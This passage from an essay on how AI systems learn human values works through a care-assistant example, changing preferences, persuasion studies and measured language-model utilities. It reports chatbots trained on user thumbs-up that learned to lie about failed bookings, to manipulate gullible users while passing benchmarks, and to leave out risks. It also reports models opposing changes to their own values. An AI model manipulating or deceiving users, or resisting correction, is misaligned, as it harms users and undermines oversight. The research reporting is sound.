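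The chain of reasons also has to end somewhere. A stair rail is good because it prevents falls, and a fall is bad because of pain and lost independence, but the assistant still needs to know how bad those are to her. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies there, and the formula does not solve it. The method does leave the assistant with fewer things to learn from scratch. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument, not an experiment, so it is unclear how many of people's values fit together this neatly. For example, the woman may have no further reason for objecting to a stranger washing her.

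### More than one number

The formula still gives everything a single number. Tan and colleagues doubt that people's values always fit on one scale. Their example is someone who has to choose between living in a democratic country where she may be poor and living securely in a country without political freedom. She may not prefer either option, yet not consider them equally good. They call this a preferential gap.

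One way to represent such gaps is to give each option a list of numbers, called a vector, with one number for each value. Suppose the woman scores three places out of ten:

| | Independence | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Her own home | 9 | 4 |
| Flat near her son | 6 | 7 |
| Flat across town | 5 | 6 |

The flat across town is worse on both counts than the flat near her son, so the assistant can rule it out. Her home is better on one count and the flat near her son is better on the other, so the assistant has no grounds for choosing between them. If it had added up the scores, it would have got 13 for each and reported a tie.

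Philosophers tell a gap from a tie by imagining a slight improvement to one option, such as a second handrail in the flat. If the two places were exactly equal before, she should now prefer the flat. If she still can't say which she would rather have, they were not equal. An assistant that treated her hesitation as a tie might move her to the flat just because it had a second handrail.

Tan and colleagues suggest that machines should model how people get from values to a decision in three stages. First, a person evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, such as safety or independence. Then she weighs the results against one another, in a way that may depend on the situation and may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides. This fits the evidence that people construct their preferences. If the woman weighs safety more heavily just after a fall, the second stage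 of the model can change while her concepts of safety and independence stay the same.

It also makes the first stage harder than it looks, because a camera can't detect a concept like helpfulness. To judge whether the carers were helpful, the assistant has to work out what the woman was trying to do and whether they made it easier. Tan and colleagues think language models may have learned a good deal about such concepts from how people use the words. They don't think these models would copy people well by themselves, and would rather use that knowledge inside a more structured model of how people decide.

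This gives the assistant a better account of what is at stake, but doesn't determine what it should do. With a gap between her home and the flat, it could choose by a further rule, such as putting safety first whenever safety falls below 5. Somebody would have to pick that rule, which would send her to the flat. Otherwise, the assistant could tell her that it has no basis for choosing and ask. A developer who wants a machine that always has an answer may find this unsatisfactory, but using a single number to get one would have required assuming how she weighs the two.

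### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

At least one large AI company now tries to train judgement into its models directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, previously used a constitution made up of separate principles. In January 2026 it published a new one, much of which explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants. Anthropic says it came to believe that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways in order to use good judgement in unforeseen situations.

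Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses "good values" to mean real care about ethics, together with the practical wisdom to apply it to a particular case, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule the company might have written. This is closer to the Supreme Court's treatment of the landowners than to Delphi's training on verdicts.

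*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the document combines judgement with some absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic accepts that rules can make a model more predictable. Azar also reports that the company uses the constitution to produce training examples and to rank the model's answers. Training therefore still involves comparing answers, as in RLHF, but a written account of good judgement guides the comparisons.

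Claude's training is only partly a matter of copying human judgement. It draws on an enormous amount of human writing, but Anthropic chose which kind of judgement to encourage rather than deriving it from the behaviour of the woman or her son. A model with good practical wisdom might ask what was wrong with the carers before ordering more of them, but it would still have to learn from the woman that the problem was the washing.

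Experiments are needed to show whether the method works. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* says that, without evidence that the constitution reliably makes models safe, parts of it read like wishful thinking. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model, one on the rules alone and one on the rules with the reasons for them, then test both on cases the rules don't cover. Cheung, Maier and Lieder's results are a good reason to run this test, since no constitution would have told the models they tested to answer "no" regardless of how the question was worded.

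## What if the machine changes the values it is learning?

An assistant that asks the woman every morning whether she felt dizzy in the night is collecting data about her health, but it is also reminding her that she might fall. If people construct many of their preferences when someone asks, months of these questions could help to form the preference for the flat that the assistant later records. Defaults and suggestions can have similar effects. If the assistant books her a lift to a day centre every Tuesday unless she cancels, she may go more often, make friends there and come to like it. The assistant would then record a preference that its own bookings had helped to create.

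A machine that learns a person's values can also change them. If it is trained to satisfy people, it may score well by making them easier to satisfy.

### Reading or short videos

Suppose a person rates an hour of reading 6 out of 10 and an hour of short videos 4. After an app recommends videos every evening for a month, she rates reading 3 and videos 9. Was the app good for her?

To compare it with an app that recommends reading, suppose she follows one app's advice for an hour on each of 60 evenings. Reading leaves her ratings at 6 and 4, while the videos change them suddenly after the 30th evening.

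| Ratings used | Total for reading | Total for videos | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ratings (6 and 4) | 360 | 240 | Reading |
| Later ratings (3 and 9) | 180 | 540 | Videos |
| Each evening's own ratings | 360 | 390 | Videos |

In the last row, the total for videos is 30 × 4 + 30 × 9 = 390. Whether videos come out ahead depends on how many evenings are counted. After 30 evenings, reading leads by 180 to 120, and videos catch up on the 50th evening. An app that planned only a month ahead would recommend reading, but one that planned two months ahead would get a higher total by changing her tastes.

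The last row also relies on the assumption that a point is worth the same to her before and after the change. Without it, her ratings from two different months can't be added, and adding the old woman's utilities to her son's requires a similar assumption. Her 9 may mean that she enjoys videos more than she ever enjoyed reading, or that she has forgotten how much she used to enjoy a good novel.

One compromise is to weight the two sets of ratings. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves in this way. In the example, reading scores higher only if her earlier ratings get more than 75% of the weight, and someone still has to choose the weights.

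### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. To the usual states, actions and rewards, they add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. An action can change both the world and the person, with probability:

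T(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he then rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

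This model gives the machine all the reward functions and how they change, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem doesn't arise. But that information doesn't determine which reward function the machine should maximise. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers. To apply them to the example, suppose that without an app the person would read on half of her evenings and watch videos on the other half, and that her ratings would stay at 6 and 4.

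| Definition | What the app maximises | Its advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each evening's rating at the time | Videos | Often rewards influence |
| Final reward | The ratings she ends up with | Videos | Ignores any objection she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | The ratings she starts with | Reading | Can lock in her starting tastes |
| Natural shifts reward | The ratings she would have had without the app | Reading | Gives up on helping her improve on those tastes |
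| Constrained real-time reward | Each evening's rating, without altering how her tastes develop | Reading | May leave the app almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Tonight's rating only | Reading | Makes the app less capable, and it can still influence her |
| Privileged reward | The ratings someone has declared correct | Depends on the ratings | Someone has to choose them |
| ParetoUD | An option that no set of ratings scores below having no app | Half and half | Often forbids everything except doing nothing |

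Using her initial ratings is risky too, although it seems to remove the incentive to change her. If she had installed the app after her month of videos, it would have recommended videos forever. It could also push her into a life she came to hate. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition makes him a poet, and he finds he can't stand it.

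Planning only one evening ahead doesn't reliably prevent a system from influencing people either. Such a system will choose clickbait, which gets a high rating tonight but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it.

The last definition in the table is the most cautious. If she moves one evening from videos to reading, the total goes up by 2 on her earlier ratings but down by 6 on her later ones. Moving an evening the other way has the opposite effect. Any change to the half-and-half split is therefore worse on one set of ratings, so the app has to keep the split. It could still find her better books and videos, if they were better on both sets of ratings.

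Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. RLHF comes closest to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that most techniques for modelling and evaluating language models still don't account for changes in preferences.

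### Training on thumbs up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on its own users' ratings. They used other language models as the users, and repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling others that a failed booking had succeeded.

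When only 2% of the users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from hints in their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of their trips.

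Most of these replies exploited wishes or weaknesses that the simulated users already had. One task came closer to changing what users wanted. In it, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the risks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and they tested no real people. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether planning further ahead makes manipulation worse. Still, the experiments show that a model can learn to manipulate simulated users without anyone asking it to.

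### How long do the changes last?

More recent experiments have measured how conversations with AI affect real people. In several of them, researchers told the model to persuade, so the results may not apply to an assistant meant to help.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked to a model about politics for about nine minutes. A month later, only 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their views remained, but a personal assistant can talk to its user again the next day. AI can also be more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured people's agreement with policies on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. Elite competitive debaters moved it by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters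 did.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. The ratings it tried to raise rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Those it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.1, and were 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

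But extreme ratings often drift towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, and the chatbot was pushing them in that direction. The comparison ratings averaged 5.4, so they had little room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. A larger study with randomly assigned directions of persuasion would be more convincing.

People's preferences about AI can also change. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people spent five minutes sharing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. About two-thirds of the participants had preferred the AI beforehand, so most of the gap seems to come from people who became more willing to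 choose a human after talking to one.

Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. Some of this may be ordinary learning, since people in the shorter experiments found the AI more supportive than they had expected. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves over successive sessions, though the study doesn't show whether one caused the other.

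Other evidence suggests that people's preferences are stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 488 of 530 people (92%) agreed that what they had written about ideal AI behaviour some 22 months earlier still represented their preferences. However, they saw their old answers before they replied. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, when the page presented an answer people had rejected as their choice, they usually accepted it. Asking the *PRISM-X* participants to write new answers first would have been a stronger test.

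### Constructive alignment

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that designers make preference change part of what they try to get right, instead of treating it as a side effect. They start from the claims that people have several layers of preferences, from passing wants to goals, commitments and lasting values; that these preferences change over time; and that people construct them partly through interaction, including with whoever is asking about them.

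Their model keeps track of the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs. It also separates what the AI does from how it presents options and asks questions, because designers can change the presentation without retraining the AI. The machine tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set her layers of preference against one another, for example by feeding a passing want that undermines a commitment.
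- **Reflective endorsement:** she should approve of what happened when she looks back at the end.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual mistakes worse where they affect what she wants.
- **Empowerment:** the less sure it is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

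The video app would pass the second test, because a person who now rates videos 9 will probably be glad she watched them. Final reward has the same weakness. The app might fail the first test if she still thought of herself as a reader. But that test measures only conflict between her preferences, so the app could pass it too by making her stop caring about reading.

Bounded influence is more promising here. Her rating for reading fell by 3 and her rating for videos rose by 5, so if the baseline is no app, her preferences have moved 8 points. A limit of 4 points would stop the app halfway through that change. If the baseline is the rival app she would otherwise have used, which recommends the same videos, the difference is zero and the app is within the limit.

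Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline and limits, which they say involves normative judgements. For a teaching system, they suggest using a student with a human tutor as the baseline. They accept that a limit on influence could harm someone whose existing preferences come from addiction, because helping them might require a large change. They haven't tested the framework, and nobody yet knows how to measure a person's layers of preference reliably. Still, the framework lets a machine do more than the most cautious of Carroll and colleagues' definitions does, and it requires designers to state which changes they will allow.

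### Help or manipulation

Suppose someone rates an hour of television 6 and an hour of piano practice 4. Her teacher nags her to practise every evening for a month, after which she rates television 3 and the piano 9. The numbers are the same as for the videos, but many people would say the teacher had helped her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their conspiracy example, where a different story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. The reward functions alone may therefore not be enough to tell which changes are legitimate.

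She would approve afterwards in both cases, so that approval doesn't distinguish them. Her approval beforehand might, if she had asked for piano lessons but not for videos. But people also change their minds about what they asked for beforehand. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant must overrule her if her earlier instruction counts, but if the later one does, an assistant that had made her stop worrying about her health would also have her permission.

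Another test is whether she knows what is happening to her. Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally convincing, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the difference. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) warns that people are probably unaware of gradual changes in how they think and act when they use AI. Secrecy is a good reason for suspicion, but few people could say how their friends shaped their taste in music, and most wouldn't call that manipulation.

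The test could instead be whether the machine changed her mind with true and relevant reasons. The chatbot that lied about bookings would fail. The persuasion experiments are harder to judge. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Its replies normally averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters before coaching. Even if every claim were true, a person might give in because she couldn't check them all, rather than because the reasons were good.

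Experiments would help a machine learn part of the standard from behaviour. The app could stop recommending videos for a month and check whether her old ratings returned, though that wouldn't prove manipulation, since the pianist might also lose interest if her teacher went away. Developers could also ask people to label examples as help or manipulation, and train a model on the labels. The model would probably learn the clear cases, but the labels are human judgements, which a machine can influence. If a chatbot can change how wrong people think an act is, it may also be able to change how wrong they think its own influence is. Rewarding a machine for influence that people call helpful gives it an incentive to do this.

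Developers could remove that incentive by collecting the labels from people the machine has never talked to, then keeping those labels fixed. But this would privilege those people's standard even if others later had good reasons to revise it. Assuming that their labels mark the right line is also a normative choice, and more labels of the same kind can't confirm it.

Suppose the assistant asks the old woman about dizziness all winter, and she then asks to move to the flat. Her son thinks the assistant helped her face the facts, and her oldest friend thinks it wore her down. If it had asked her every morning what she was looking forward to at home, she might have asked to stay. Whichever she asked for, the assistant would have an accurate record of what she said she wanted.

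## Could a machine work out for itself what is valuable?

If the woman's answers depend on how the assistant asks, the assistant might instead work out for itself what is valuable. This could mean three things. The assistant could have preferences of its own and apply them consistently, recommending the flat in every case like hers. It could work out what she would want if she knew more and had longer to think. Or it could discover that safety matters more than independence, whatever she or anyone else believes. People often confuse these ideas, but a machine could do any one of them without the others.

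### Measuring a language model's preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for consistent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. A "preference" here is a pattern in the answers and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

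Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about a selection, concentrating on pairs whose order was still unclear. They then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number. If x's average utility is 1 point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The formula works much like the Bradley–Terry model, except that some outcomes can have noisier utilities than others.

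The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a circular preference among three outcomes a quarter of the time, while the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models' choices between gambles were also closer to what expected utility predicts. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

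Some of the utilities were disturbing. To compare the lives of people in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country:

utility of N lives = a × ln N + b

They then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives equalled one atheist life. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny such preferences if someone asks it directly.

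These ratios are less reliable than they look. If a is 1 for both countries, a ratio of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3 between their values of b, because ln 10 is about 2.3. If a is 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough. So a model that hardly responds to the number of lives can produce a huge ratio from a slight leaning towards one country. The leaning is still worrying, but the ratio is a poor guide to how many people the model would sacrifice.

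### Do the preferences hold up?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording of the questions affected the results. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities of the two models they tested changed little.

The order of the options mattered in close cases. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that letter. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders made the utilities fit better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the habit were simply a bias towards a letter.

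If a model can answer only "A" or "B", its answer counts as a preference even when it is indifferent or would have said "it depends". Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and also let them answer "equal" or "depends". Depending on the model, "equal" and "depends" together made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers.

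The models may still have values, because "depends" may be the best answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. When Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values using only the decisive answers, the ranking usually agreed better with the models' forced choices in detailed dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

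In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. If the woman prefers the flat to the nursing home, she should also prefer the same flat with a better view to the nursing home. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each. They then had models choose between each of the seven versions, including the original, and each of 30 other outcomes. A model with consistent preferences should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one.

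On average, the models passed this test in 59.5% of cases. When they saw two versions of the same outcome side by side, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. The test is strict, because even a drop from 11 choices in 20 to 10 counts as a failure. But if the seven scores came in a random order without ties, only one set in 5,040 would pass. The models' preferences had a lot of structure, but less than a utility function requires.

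Larger models did not reliably do better, as these pass rates show:

| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning before answering helped all of these models except GLM-4.5. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, which people also disagree about. A model may use different rankings in different contexts. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than one.

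Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, with instructions promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. AI judges that could not see the promise compared entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. They preferred the entry for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

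The models could have done better, since they produced the winning entry 76.8% of the time when urged to try hard. They also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so they responded to some outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman's results are good evidence that a model does not pursue its ranking as a goal in everything it does. The ranking could still affect an assistant's choice between two care plans, since that choice is much closer to the task that produced the ranking.

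### A consistent assistant that wants her to fall

A future model could pass all these tests and still have terrible values. The woman's utilities were 1 for staying at home in good health, 0.7 for the flat, and 0 for a bad fall followed by a nursing home. Subtracting each number from 1 gives 0, 0.3 and 1. This reverses her preferences, but the new utility function still meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

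If she has a 60% chance of managing safely at home, the original function recommends the flat. The reversed function gives staying 0.4 and the flat 0.3, so an assistant that maximised it would keep her at home because she might fall. The assistant's preferences would still be consistent, and nobody could trick it into paying for a series of trades that left it where it started.

Consistency is still useful, because it makes a machine easier to predict. Ajayi and colleagues think people need consistency to trust a machine, but they say its values must also be reasonable. A contradiction can also reveal a mistake, as it did in the majority verdicts about whether the woman should move. But removing contradictions doesn't show which of the remaining values are right. Perfect consistency would not make it any better for GPT-4o to value lives by nationality.

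### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on AI safety, proposed that a very powerful AI should start from human values and extend them. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

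The woman might refuse a stair rail because she blames her slippers for her falls. Yudkowsky would count what she would want if she knew the real risk, thought faster, were more like the person she wishes she were, and had developed further alongside other people. If she is rude to carers and wishes she weren't, the machine should give weight to that wish.

Yudkowsky describes three ways the prediction can become less trustworthy. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much her wishes contradict each other, for example if she would want a visitor when nobody came but want to be alone when somebody did.

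If people construct their preferences, predictions of what they would decide could vary widely. Suppose the assistant simulates her thinking about the move 1,000 times. She often chooses the flat when she considers broken hips first, and often stays at home when she considers her neighbours first. She chooses the flat in 550 of the simulations. That small lead is a poor reason for the assistant to pick the flat. Yudkowsky would have the machine leave the options open when it can't predict what people would decide.

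His full proposal covers everyone alive, so the machine also has to deal with disagreement. It acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, but it weighs wishes by strength and clarity as well as by number. A firm, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The machine also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the predictions are too chaotic, an early version should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

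Part of this could be tested today. The assistant could predict that the woman will accept the rail once a physiotherapist has explained the risk, arrange the visit and see whether she does. Nobody could test a prediction about what she would want after fifty more years of moral growth in this way. Yudkowsky himself thinks that people should not act on a friend's supposed volition if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He suggests that different precautions apply to a powerful AI, but the rule for friends seems sensible for a care assistant, at least until there is evidence that its longer-term predictions are reliable.

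### Who chooses the procedure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. The designers give the machine a procedure for finding out what is valuable instead of telling it. Tarleton (2010), in a later paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts this with programming in a particular moral theory, which he expects to run into many philosophical and practical difficulties. A machine programmed with the wrong theory will follow it anyway, while one using a good procedure might find the mistake.

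But someone still has to choose the procedure. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Programmers would have to define what it means to know more or to be a better person, and whose wishes to include. They would also need normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described to separate the woman's mistakes from her values.

Yudkowsky hoped that the first procedure would only have to be good enough to find a better one, which people would prefer and which could replace it. He accepted that different starting points might lead to different final procedures. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* reports that he considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. In the paper, he does call the essay obsolete, because he had confused a procedure for choosing humanity's future with a description of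 a pleasant one, but he kept the procedure as a proposed starting point.

He also discusses a final check by someone he calls the Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve or veto it but not change it. Even this is risky, because he expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today. The America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800, and a judge from that time might have vetoed the abolition of slavery.

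Without a judge, a majority could do great harm. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of humanity had selfish extrapolated wishes, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. When a reader objected that some rights should not depend on a vote, Yudkowsky replied that he would get at least three wrong if he listed ten. That is a good reason to be modest about such a list, but leaving the rights out is also a moral choice, and the excluded 20% would bear the consequences.

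### Would a better reasoner find moral truths?

A different kind of indirect normativity would tell the machine to do what is morally right and leave it to find out what that is. This makes sense if moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. On this view, slavery was wrong even where almost everyone accepted it. People later came to see that it was wrong, partly through argument. A machine that reasoned better than people, and had nothing to gain from the answer, might correct moral mistakes that we still make.

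Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what people care about, or would care about on reflection. They can agree that a machine might find factual errors and contradictions in the woman's views. But they think that once it had corrected those, it would have no further fact to discover about how much her independence is worth.

A realist might reply that people also make mistakes in mathematics, and nobody concludes that there are no mathematical truths. The comparison helps the realist, but a mathematician can check a machine's proof line by line. If the assistant claimed that three more years of life outweigh having strangers in the house, her son would have no such method. He could compare the claim with moral judgements he already trusts, but that test would rely partly on his own judgement.

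Agreement between machines may not be a reliable check on whether their values are right. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models grew more capable. This could happen because the models were all getting closer to the truth, but the researchers suspect it happens because the models' training data overlap. Models trained on the same data can share the same errors, just as students who learned from the same textbook can give the same wrong answers.

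Yudkowsky thought his proposal would capture any moral argument that every open-minded person would accept, because people would accept such an argument once they knew more and had thought for longer. It would not capture a moral truth that people would reject however long they thought about it. To act on such a truth, a machine would have to overrule everyone's considered objections, and nobody else could tell whether it was right.

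Even a machine that found the moral truth might not act on it. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, could in principle go with almost any final goal. A con man, for example, may understand what his victim values better than her own family does, and use that knowledge to rob her. Bostrom's thesis, like Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", implies that learning more facts won't by itself give a machine good aims.

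Some realists think that a fully rational being who recognised a moral truth would be moved by it. This need not refute Bostrom's thesis, because a machine that ignored the truth might not be fully rational in the realist's sense but could still be very good at achieving its goals. As a teenager, Yudkowsky thought he only needed to build a powerful machine that could improve itself to get a friendly AI. He later called this a huge philosophical blunder.

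The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't predict which goals a model will have after training on human writing. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, more capable models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring. Less reassuringly, they were also more opposed to future changes in their own values, although the researchers say this doesn't show that the models would resist such changes.

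### Models that rate other models

Developers already delegate a smaller part of this work to machines. In AI feedback, they write down principles and have a language model compare answers in place of a human annotator. Anthropic introduced one version in 2022 and uses its constitution to rank Claude's answers.

Suppose the principle is to respect a person's independence while keeping her safe. One model writes two care plans for the woman. A second model, the judge, compares the plans against the principle and gives a 70% probability that plan A is better. A reward model trained on such probabilities learns to score plan A about 0.85 points above plan B, as it would if 70% of human annotators had preferred plan A.

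People still write the principle, choose the judge model, select the questions and decide whether to release the finished model. The judge model also learned from human writing and, usually, from human ratings. The developers decided that independence and safety both matter, but the part that takes judgement is weighing them in this woman's case, and the judge model does that instead of a person.

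Small human choices, such as the wording of an instruction, can affect thousands of comparisons. To change the utilities of a small Llama model, Mazeika and colleagues had a larger model vote on each question as six simulated American citizens, with profiles based on census data. They told the larger model not to assume that Democrats hold far-left views or that Republicans hold moderate ones. They then trained the small model to match the votes, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that the small model learned the simulated views, but it doesn't show that the model learned what Americans value, because no real citizens voted.

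Developers can test an AI judge by swapping the order of the answers to see whether it favours a particular letter. They can also allow "depends" as a verdict, so that a forced choice doesn't hide a difficult case. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes another check, which is to replace a third answer and see whether the judge changes its ranking of the first two. Wu found that pressure can make AI judges abandon their choices, which is a reason to test for that too.

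Passing these tests would show that a judge is consistent, but someone also has to check whether its decisions are good. Suppose it makes 100,000 comparisons and people review a random 1,000. If it makes a certain serious mistake in ten of the 100,000, the reviewers have about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. They would do better to look for cases where a mistake would matter most, such as plans that restrict what someone can do at home. If a reviewer finds that the judge prefers plans that lock the woman's front door at night, she can correct that label. To prevent the same mistake elsewhere, she will probably have to rewrite the principle, which means deciding when, if ever, it is right to lock someone in.

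## What should a machine learn when people interpret a value differently?

Suppose the reviewer rewrites the principle to say that the assistant must respect the woman's independence. The woman, her son and her neighbour all agree to this, but the woman and her son disagree about what independence means. She means deciding who comes into her house, while he means getting about without help, which would be easier in a flat with no stairs. The neighbour understands independence as the woman does but disagrees with her about how much it matters, and would give up more of it for safety.

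Much of the research does not address either kind of disagreement. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and many used preferences as a stand-in. The sample covers frequently cited papers from 2016 to 2024, so it may miss later improvements.

### One word, several meanings

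Developers often ask annotators which of two answers is more helpful. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Specialists in psychological testing call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people.

To find out whether annotators interpret a word like "helpful" differently, researchers have to ask them how they understood it, or look for particular items that different groups answer differently. Repeating the question won't reveal the difference, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can answer consistently. If annotators understood the question differently, developers need a better question. If they understood it the same way but care about different things, it may be right for the AI to give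 different people different answers.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, model meaning and weight separately. A grounding scores each course of action by how well it fits each value. A value system is a set of weights, adding up to 1, for how much each value matters:

overall score = (weight of value 1 × score on value 1) + (weight of value 2 × score on value 2) + …

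Suppose the three people score the woman's home and the flat near her son out of ten, with independence first and safety second:

| | Weight on independence | Scores for home | Scores for flat | Home overall | Flat overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
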